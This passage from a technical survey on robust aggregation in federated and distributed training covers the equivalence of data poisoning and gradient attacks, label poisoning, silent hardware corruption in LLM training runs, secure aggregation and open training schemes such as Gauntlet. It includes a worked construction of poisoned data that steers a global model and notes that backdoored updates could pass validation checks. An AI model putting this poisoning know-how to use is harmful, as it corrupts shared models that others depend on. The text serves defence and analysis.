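where $\mathcal L_i$ measures how badly user $i$'s model fits that user's data $\mathcal D_i$, and $\mathcal R$ penalises the distance between the local and the global model. They prove that an attacker can reach the same global models by either route, under these conditions:

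- The losses are convex and the learning rate is constant.
- The penalty grows without limit as a local model moves away from the global one.
- A user who supplies enough honest data gets a local model as close as desired to the one that produced the data, whatever the other users send.
- The gradient attack converges, meaning that the vectors the attacker sends settle down to a limit.

Then, if a gradient attack can bring the global model to some target, a fixed set of poisoned data can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes, and vice versa.

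A common choice of penalty shows why. If $\mathcal R$ is the squared distance $\lambda\|\rho-\theta_i\|^2$, the best global model for given local models is their mean. Suppose nine of ten users have so much data that their one-parameter models stay at 1, and the attacker wants the global model at 5. By the same algebra as in Lemma 1, the attacker's local model has to be $10\cdot5-9=41$. The attacker generates random inputs and labels them using a model with parameter 41. With enough of these examples, the local model settles close to 41 and the global model close to 5. The attacker does every computation correctly, so a server that checked them would find no errors.

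*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that attacks built this way succeeded against federated linear regression and classification. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that very little poisoned data was enough. They also found a simple protection, which replaces the squared distance in the penalty with a smoothed version of the plain distance. A user's gradient with respect to the global model then cannot be longer than $\lambda$. The server can ignore any longer gradient as impossible, so the penalty limits each user's influence much as clipping at $C=\lambda$ would.

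The equivalence matters because critics often call the Byzantine model unrealistic and data poisoning realistic. Where the theorem applies, data poisoning can do the same damage to the final model as a Byzantine worker. However, a data poisoner cannot choose the output of each round, and the theorem does not cover attacks that keep the parameters moving back and forth forever. It also does not cover deep networks, which are not convex. Bareilles and colleagues cite later work on turning gradient attacks into poisoned data, *Inverting gradient attacks makes powerful data poisoning* (2025) by Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi.

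### Wrong labels

Some poisoning attacks change only the labels and leave the inputs alone. For instance, a few users of a large organisation's email system might mark spam as ordinary mail to mislead a filter that learns from their reports. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, argue that plain averaging can be the better defence against this kind of attack. Lemma 1 does not apply here because it assumes that a faulty worker can send any vector, and a worker with poisoned labels cannot freely choose the length or direction of its gradient.

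They describe the problem with two numbers. One is $\xi$, the largest distance between any honest worker's gradient and the honest mean, which measures how heterogeneous the data are. The other is $A$, the largest distance between any poisoned worker's gradient and the honest mean. Under the Byzantine model $A$ has no limit. For softmax regression, a simple classifier with $K$ classes, they prove that

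$$A\;\leq\;2\sqrt K\,\max_w\|\bar a_w\|,$$

where $\bar a_w$ is the average of worker $w$'s inputs and no input has a negative entry. Pixel values satisfy this condition. The part of the gradient that belongs to one class is an average of the inputs, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, whatever the labels are. It can therefore be no longer than $\bar a_w$. The $K$ parts together are at most $\sqrt K$ times as long, and the distance between two such gradients is at most twice that. The same argument gives the same kind of limit for $\xi$.

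The reason the mean does well takes one line. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of poisoned workers, $\bar g$ the mean of the honest gradients and $\bar p$ the mean of the poisoned ones. Then

$$(1-\delta)\,\bar g+\delta\,\bar p-\bar g=\delta\,(\bar p-\bar g),$$

so the average misses the honest mean by at most $\delta A$. A robust rule misses it by at most $\rho\,\xi$ (here $\rho$ is a constant of the rule, no longer the global model), and Peng and colleagues show that $\rho$ cannot be smaller than $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when up to a third of the workers are poisoned. With one poisoned worker in ten, the two limits are $0.1A$ for the mean and at best $0.125\,\xi$ for a robust rule. The mean has the better guarantee whenever $A$ is below $1.25\,\xi$, which means that the poisoned gradients stand out little more than the most unusual honest ones.

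Their theorems extend this comparison to a whole training run with noisy gradients and momentum, for losses that need not be convex. After many rounds, the average squared length of the true gradient is of order $\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule and $\delta^2A^2$ for the mean. They also prove that no method that treats all workers alike can guarantee an error below the order of $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$. The mean therefore achieves the best possible order when $A$ is no larger than $\xi$.

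The table gives the errors, up to constant factors, when $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same size. Centered clipping shortens each vector's difference from a reference point, and FABA repeatedly drops the vector farthest from the mean.

| Rule | Order of the error | $\delta=10\%$, in units of $\xi^2$ | $\delta=30\%$, in units of $\xi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 |
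| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.02 | 9 |
| Centered clipping | $\delta\,\xi^2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Peng and colleagues tested this with ten workers, one of them poisoned. In one attack, the poisoned worker changed every label $b$ to $9-b$. In the other, it switched each label to the one to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. They trained softmax regression and a small neural network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR10, dividing the data among the workers in three ways.

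When every worker had a random share of the data, averaging had no advantage. In softmax regression, all the rules came close to the accuracy reached without an attack, but the mean was visibly the worst. With moderately uneven shares, FABA and LFighter, a defence designed for label poisoning, did best in softmax regression, and those two and the mean did best on CIFAR10. In the extreme case, where each worker held all the examples of one class and no others, every rule lost accuracy. The mean lost the least in all the models, and the trimmed mean failed altogether on the neural networks. Peng and colleagues also measured $\xi$ and $A$ during training and found them close to each other in the extreme case, as their theory requires.

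A robust rule does badly when one worker has all the sevens. That worker's gradient differs from all the others, so the rule tends to discard it, and the model can't learn to recognize sevens from any other worker's data. Part of the loss is also unavoidable, because the poisoned worker is the only one with examples of its class.

This division of the data is about as heterogeneous as ten workers can be, so the clearest wins for the mean come from an unusual case. The attacker is also restricted to relabeling its own examples, whereas inventing inputs or scaling up its gradient could make $A$ arbitrarily large. Because of this restriction, the result does not conflict with Farhadkhani and colleagues' theorem. Their attacker can label any number of made-up inputs, and under the squared penalty the resulting local model can pull on the global one without limit.

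### A billion phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, object that attack papers assume an attacker controls up to 25% of the participants, and defence papers up to 50%. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning, had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. They consider only two kinds of attack practical. In one, the attacker poisons data in advance without access to the model. In the other, the attacker fully controls some phones, sees the model and adapts the messages they send during training.

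They tested plain averaging against both, using existing attacks and improved ones of their own. All the attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, so the study did not cover backdoors. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Data set | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Controlled clients, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
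| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, and that this contradicts earlier claims that it cannot converge with even one compromised client. The data poisoning column supports the first conclusion well, but the last column supports it less, since controlling one client in 10,000 lowered accuracy by nine or ten percentage points on two of the three data sets.

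Experiments of this kind cannot contradict Lemma 1, which applies only to rounds in which a Byzantine worker takes part. Most rounds in a large federated system include no such worker. If the server draws 100 phones per round and an attacker controls 0.01% of all phones, only about one round in a hundred includes a controlled phone. In the other rounds, no faulty worker has any weight in the average, so the lemma does not apply, and the honest phones can repair some of the damage. When a controlled phone is drawn, it could still send a vector long enough to put the parameters anywhere. The accuracies in the table mean that the tested attacks either did not do this or did it without lasting effect.

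Clipping is a simple way to close this gap. If 1% of the phones in a round are faulty, they can shift the clipped average by at most $0.02\,C$. In the experiments, clipping protected the model as well as much more complicated rules did, and with robust rules in place, attackers who controlled 1% of the clients lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Limiting how much data each client may contribute was also highly effective against data poisoning. Federated averaging gives more weight to clients with more data, so the limit reduces an attacker's influence. It can also hinder Farhadkhani and colleagues' construction, which may need many made-up examples.

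The argument that attackers will be few is weaker where one person can register many accounts. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite Facebook's report that it removed about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. For a service that learns from whatever its accounts submit, a 25% share of malicious accounts is not absurd.

Smaller federations, such as a few dozen banks or hospitals that train a model together, are not protected by their numbers either. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective in this setting, even against plain averaging. They argue that attackers who control the messages also pose little risk, because the members sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. That is a reason to expect few attacks, but it has little bearing on accidents. If all the members take part in every round, a corrupted vector from any one of them enters the average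 with its full weight.

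## Where arbitrary faults arise in real training

Accidents can corrupt a vector even where nobody has a reason to attack. In a single company's data centre, one cause is silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong result without reporting an error. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a study of Meta's machines, describes defective hardware that computed the whole-number part of $1.1^3$ as 0 instead of 1, and that of $1.1^{107}$ as 32,809 instead of 26,854. Because 32,809 looks plausible, programs carried on with it, and some could write truncated files with no trace of the cause. The errors depended on the input, so a test with other numbers could miss them.

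Error-correcting memory can repair flipped bits in stored data, but it cannot detect an error that happens during a calculation (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*).

### How often it happens in training

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its language models, lists 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Silent data corruption caused six of them, or one every nine days. Google's *Gemini* (2023) gives a similar expected rate of one event every week or two.

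*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) attributes 37 interruptions in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, or 5.5% of the total, to numerical errors or silent corruption. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers, though some of the searches took days. An adversary who moves to a new machine every round is therefore a poor model of these faults, and Alistarh and colleagues' assumption of a fixed faulty set is closer.

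Visible failures are much more common. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. Their system takes only the affected group of machines offline while the others continue. When the group rejoins, it sends a zero gradient for the step it missed, much as Blanchard and colleagues count a missing vector as zero.

All these counts leave out corruption that nobody noticed, so the true rates may be higher.

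### What it does to gradients

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model with exactly the same sequence of operations, so any difference in their results came from the fault. To measure the error in a single step, they copied the healthy machine's parameters to the faulty one after every update. In the worst case, the norm of the error was 5.1% of the norm of the correct gradient.

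A plain average dilutes a small error in one gradient. On 16,000 GPUs, the Llama 3 system had 128 groups of machines that each computed a gradient on their own data. If one group's gradient is off by 5.1% of its length, the average is off by only 0.04% of that length. To reverse the average's direction and keep its length, the group would have to send −255 times the mean of the other 127 gradients.

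In further tests, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate. During pre-training, the loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, although the parameters drifted apart. Fine-tuning an existing model gave less reassuring results. The table combines three experiments on some of the machines, and its last column gives the accuracy after fine-tuning on CosmosQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

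| Machine | Wrong values in the attention layers' forward output | Worst gradient error | Accuracy on CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | None | 90.8% |
| Node 11 | 1 in 35 | 5.1% | 90.6% |
| Node 10 | 1 in 209 | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| Node 6 | 1 in 585 million | 0.4% | 0% |

Node 6 made far fewer errors than the other two but ruined the model, which had scored 56% before fine-tuning. The loss jumped near the end of the run, so training had no time to recover, as would happen after an attack in the last round. On other machines the loss jumped earlier, and the final models were fine.

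The study covers 15 machines, each training alone, so it does not measure what happens when thousands of healthy machines share the average with a faulty one. It also provides little evidence about rare, very large errors. Altenbernd and colleagues studied those by flipping bits in a GPU's matrix multiplications. Their models used a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Flipping the sign bit turns 0.5 into −0.5, but flipping the top exponent bit turns it into about $1.7\times10^{38}$. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the final loss. Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, raised its length from about 2 to between 100 and $10^{19}$, and sometimes to infinity.

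These faults come close to the arbitrary vector of Lemma 1, though nobody chooses their direction. The experiment injected them in one out of ten training steps, far more often than they occur in practice, so it shows how bad a fault can be rather than how bad one usually is. Salpekar and colleagues reported parameters that jumped by ten million, so very large errors do happen in production.

Altenbernd and colleagues followed the common practice of shortening any gradient longer than 1 to length 1 before each update. This limits the size of the step, but if the corrupted part of a gradient has length $10^{19}$ and the rest has length 2, the shortened gradient still points almost exactly in the direction of the corrupted part.

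The calculation can also return NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result. Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so one worker can ruin the whole average without sending a large number. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) notes that exchanging results between machines helps such errors spread.

Researchers do not yet agree on which calculations are most vulnerable. Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, had little lasting influence on learning. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports persistent deviations after forward-pass faults in the part of the attention mechanism that determines which words the model relates to one another. Protecting the vulnerable calculations increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%, but this study too tested artificial faults on small models.

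### Checking the machines

The safeguards these companies describe are designed to find bad hardware and don't change how gradients are averaged. Most rely on deterministic computation, in which repeating a calculation on healthy hardware gives exactly the same bits. If two machines do the same work and their results differ, one of them is faulty.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a training system that immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums of each chip's intermediate results. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those repeats confirmed a hardware fault, or about one step in 6,700. The system finds a faulty machine within minutes. On earlier runs, engineers could need many hours to find one, and then had to redo the steps it might have corrupted.

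Other checks do not wait for a suspicious step:

- Google's first Gemini system also scanned idle and standby machines.
- *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes checks that run during idle phases of the computation.
- Meta runs the same short training job several times on one server and compares the saved models.
- ByteDance combines a fixed test workload within each machine with replays across machines, and admits that both are costly.
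- *SCOUT* (2026) has groups of machines process the same input between training steps. It varies the input because some defective GPUs fail only on particular values.

Blanchard and colleagues rejected replication because it would waste most of the machines' work. These systems make it practical by repeating only a small part of the computation. Ma and colleagues suggest adding one group of machines that repeats another group's work in every step. With 128 groups, this would add about 0.8% to the computation, and each group would be checked once every 128 steps if the extra group cycled through them in turn.

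A system that repeats only suspicious steps would probably have missed Node 10, which kept corrupting gradients while the loss looked normal. A defective chip passes a test only by luck, but an attacker who recognised the test could compute correctly until it was over.

A defective chip does not use information about the other workers' gradients, even though all-reduce passes partial sums through its machine. Its errors are not coordinated with those of other chips either, although a shared software bug can make many machines fail in the same way. The omniscient, colluding adversary is therefore much stronger than any fault in these reports. However, the reports are about reliability, so the fact that they don't mention sabotage is only weak evidence that none occurred.

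### Phones and institutions

In federated learning, participants control their own devices, so any of them can deliberately send a wrong vector, which can have any length unless the server clips it. Many systems also use secure aggregation, which makes individual vectors harder to inspect because the server learns only their sum.

One building block for this is Shamir's secret sharing, which Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, describe. Suppose three phones want to add up one entry of their gradients, and the values are 3, 5 and 4. Each phone hides its value as the constant term of a random straight line, for example $3+2z$, $5-z$ and $4+z$. It then sends the line's height at $z=1$ to phone 1, at $z=2$ to phone 2 and at $z=3$ to phone 3. Phone 1 ends up with 5, 4 and 5, which add up to 14, and phone 2 with 7, 3 and 6, which add up to 16. The sum of the three lines is also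 a line. It passes through 14 at $z=1$ and 16 at $z=2$, so it must be $12+2z$, and the total is 12. No phone can work out another's line from the single point it received. (Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders, so that the points carry no information at all.)

If the third phone enters −1,000 instead of 4, the total becomes −992, and no single point gives the phone away.

Addition takes little work here because each phone adds the numbers it received. The median and the trimmed mean require comparing and sorting hidden numbers, which takes much more work. Secure aggregation is therefore easier to use with the linear rules that Lemma 1 shows to be unsafe. Differential privacy creates a different difficulty because the random noise added to each update spreads the honest vectors further apart, and a robust rule's permitted error grows with that spread.

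Touat and colleagues avoid the overhead of sorting by finding the median through a series of secret votes. In each vote, every participant says whether its value is at most some number $p$, and the system reveals only a slightly noisy count. Take the first entries from the example with the reversed gradient: 1, 1, 2, 0 and the attacker's −9. At $p=0$ the count is two out of five, so the median is above 0. At $p=2$ the count is five, so the median is at most 2. Repeatedly halving the interval leads to the median, 1. Because participants can only answer yes or no, the attacker's −9 counts as one vote, and −9,000 would count no more.

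The method tolerates Byzantine participants if they are less than a quarter of the total. Small committees share the work. In experiments with up to a million participants, each participant sent and received almost a thousand times less data than under the closest competing method. It is a research protocol for systems without a central server, and these experiments do not show that any phone service uses it.

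Secure aggregation hides the honest vectors from an attacker, but the attacker can still estimate their sum from the models the server broadcasts. Collusion is easy for anyone who can register many accounts.

It is much less clear how often people attack such systems. Bagdasaryan et al. and Shejwalkar et al. ran their attacks in simulation, which shows what an attacker could achieve but not whether anyone has tried. An operator using secure aggregation might never detect an attack, because it has no record of the individual vectors.

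When hospitals or banks train a model together, accidental faults are more likely than deliberate attacks. Data centres can check a suspicious calculation by repeating it on another machine, but this is hard to do in federated learning because the institution would have to hand over the private data that the method is meant to keep in-house.

### Training with strangers

Some projects train language models over the internet on machines with many different owners, and several of these projects control who may join. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that INTELLECT-1 trained a ten-billion-parameter model on up to 14 approved nodes, which combined their updates by all-reduce. Approval keeps out most strangers, but an approved machine that fails can still corrupt the average.

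Its successor, *INTELLECT-2* (2025), trains a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the results. Contributors' machines only generate the attempts, so they send no gradients for the system to average. Validators check that each attempt is genuine, and separate training machines compute the updates from those that pass. Checking an attempt is also much faster than generating it, whereas the only sure way to check a gradient is to recompute it.

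In an open run, anyone with suitable hardware can send updates. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a scheme that pays contributors in cryptocurrency according to how useful their updates are. A validator tests an update $\Delta$ by taking a small step with it and measuring how much the loss falls on randomly chosen text:

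$$\text{score}=L(x)-L(x-\beta\Delta).$$

A reversed gradient raises the loss and gets a negative score. The test works because the training text is public, so the validator has clean data and can use it to tell honest gradients from faulty ones even when half the contributors are faulty. All contributors also draw on the same collection of text, so the 2017 papers' assumption of identically distributed data is more plausible here than in training on phones.

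Scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator keeps a long-term ranking. The first live run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. In each round, the validator tested only five contributors and averaged the updates of the 15 with the best records. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a contributor could send one enormous update before its score dropped, so they scale every update to the same length before averaging.

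The run also used only the sign of each entry in the average, which fixes how far each parameter moves. This alone would not have stopped one faulty contributor from reversing the direction. If 14 contributors send +1 for a parameter and the fifteenth sends −20, the sum is −6 and the parameter moves the wrong way.

Covenant-72B uses the same scheme to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each contributor has at least eight high-end GPUs, takes 30 training steps on its own, and sends the compressed change in its parameters. The system scales these updates relative to their median length and takes a plain average of at most 20. If this limits each update to about the median length, the bound for clipped averages applies, and a single faulty contributor among 20 can shift the average by at most a tenth of that length. An attacker would need many accounts among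 the selected contributors to shift it much further.

This setting comes closest to the omniscient adversary model. Contributors upload their updates to online storage that all the others can read, so a contributor that waits until shortly before the deadline can see what others have sent. It also knows the aggregation rule. Lidin and colleagues worry mainly that a contributor could copy someone else's update and collect the payment without doing any work, or register several times and submit the same update under each name.

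To catch copying, the validator assigns each contributor its own portion of text and checks whether the update helps more on that portion than on other text, which a copied update usually doesn't. Payment also rises with the square of the gap between a contributor's score and the lowest score. If that gap is proportional to computing power, someone who splits ten GPUs among ten accounts earns a tenth as much in total as they would with one account. This discourages people who want money, but an attacker who wants to damage the model may accept the loss.

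The checks can miss backdoors, because an update that moves the model towards one could still score well on ordinary text. The scheme also relies on a trusted party, which in the 2025 version was the validator with the largest financial stake. That validator chose whose updates to include.

Neither account of Gauntlet describes a specific attack on a live run. The 2025 paper reports that scaling the updates greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine contributors, which suggests that there were some, but it does not say how many or what they did. In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, and the system used 16.9. The difference of 7.5 is not a count of attackers, because the limit of 20 updates per round would have excluded at least 4.4 on average even if all had passed the checks. Lidin and colleagues give poor quality, failed checks and suspected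 copying as possible reasons for excluding the rest, at most about three per round.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for the older LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. If anyone tried to wreck the run, they failed, though a good score on a general test does not rule out a backdoor.

Self-interest is the better-documented problem. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) reports that an earlier project on the same blockchain paid only the owner of the best model, which encouraged participants to hoard their models instead of sharing them. *Agora* reports that its training loss stayed close to that of a centralised run even though participants' machines kept failing. This is good evidence that open training can survive crashes, but it doesn't show whether open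 training can resist false updates.
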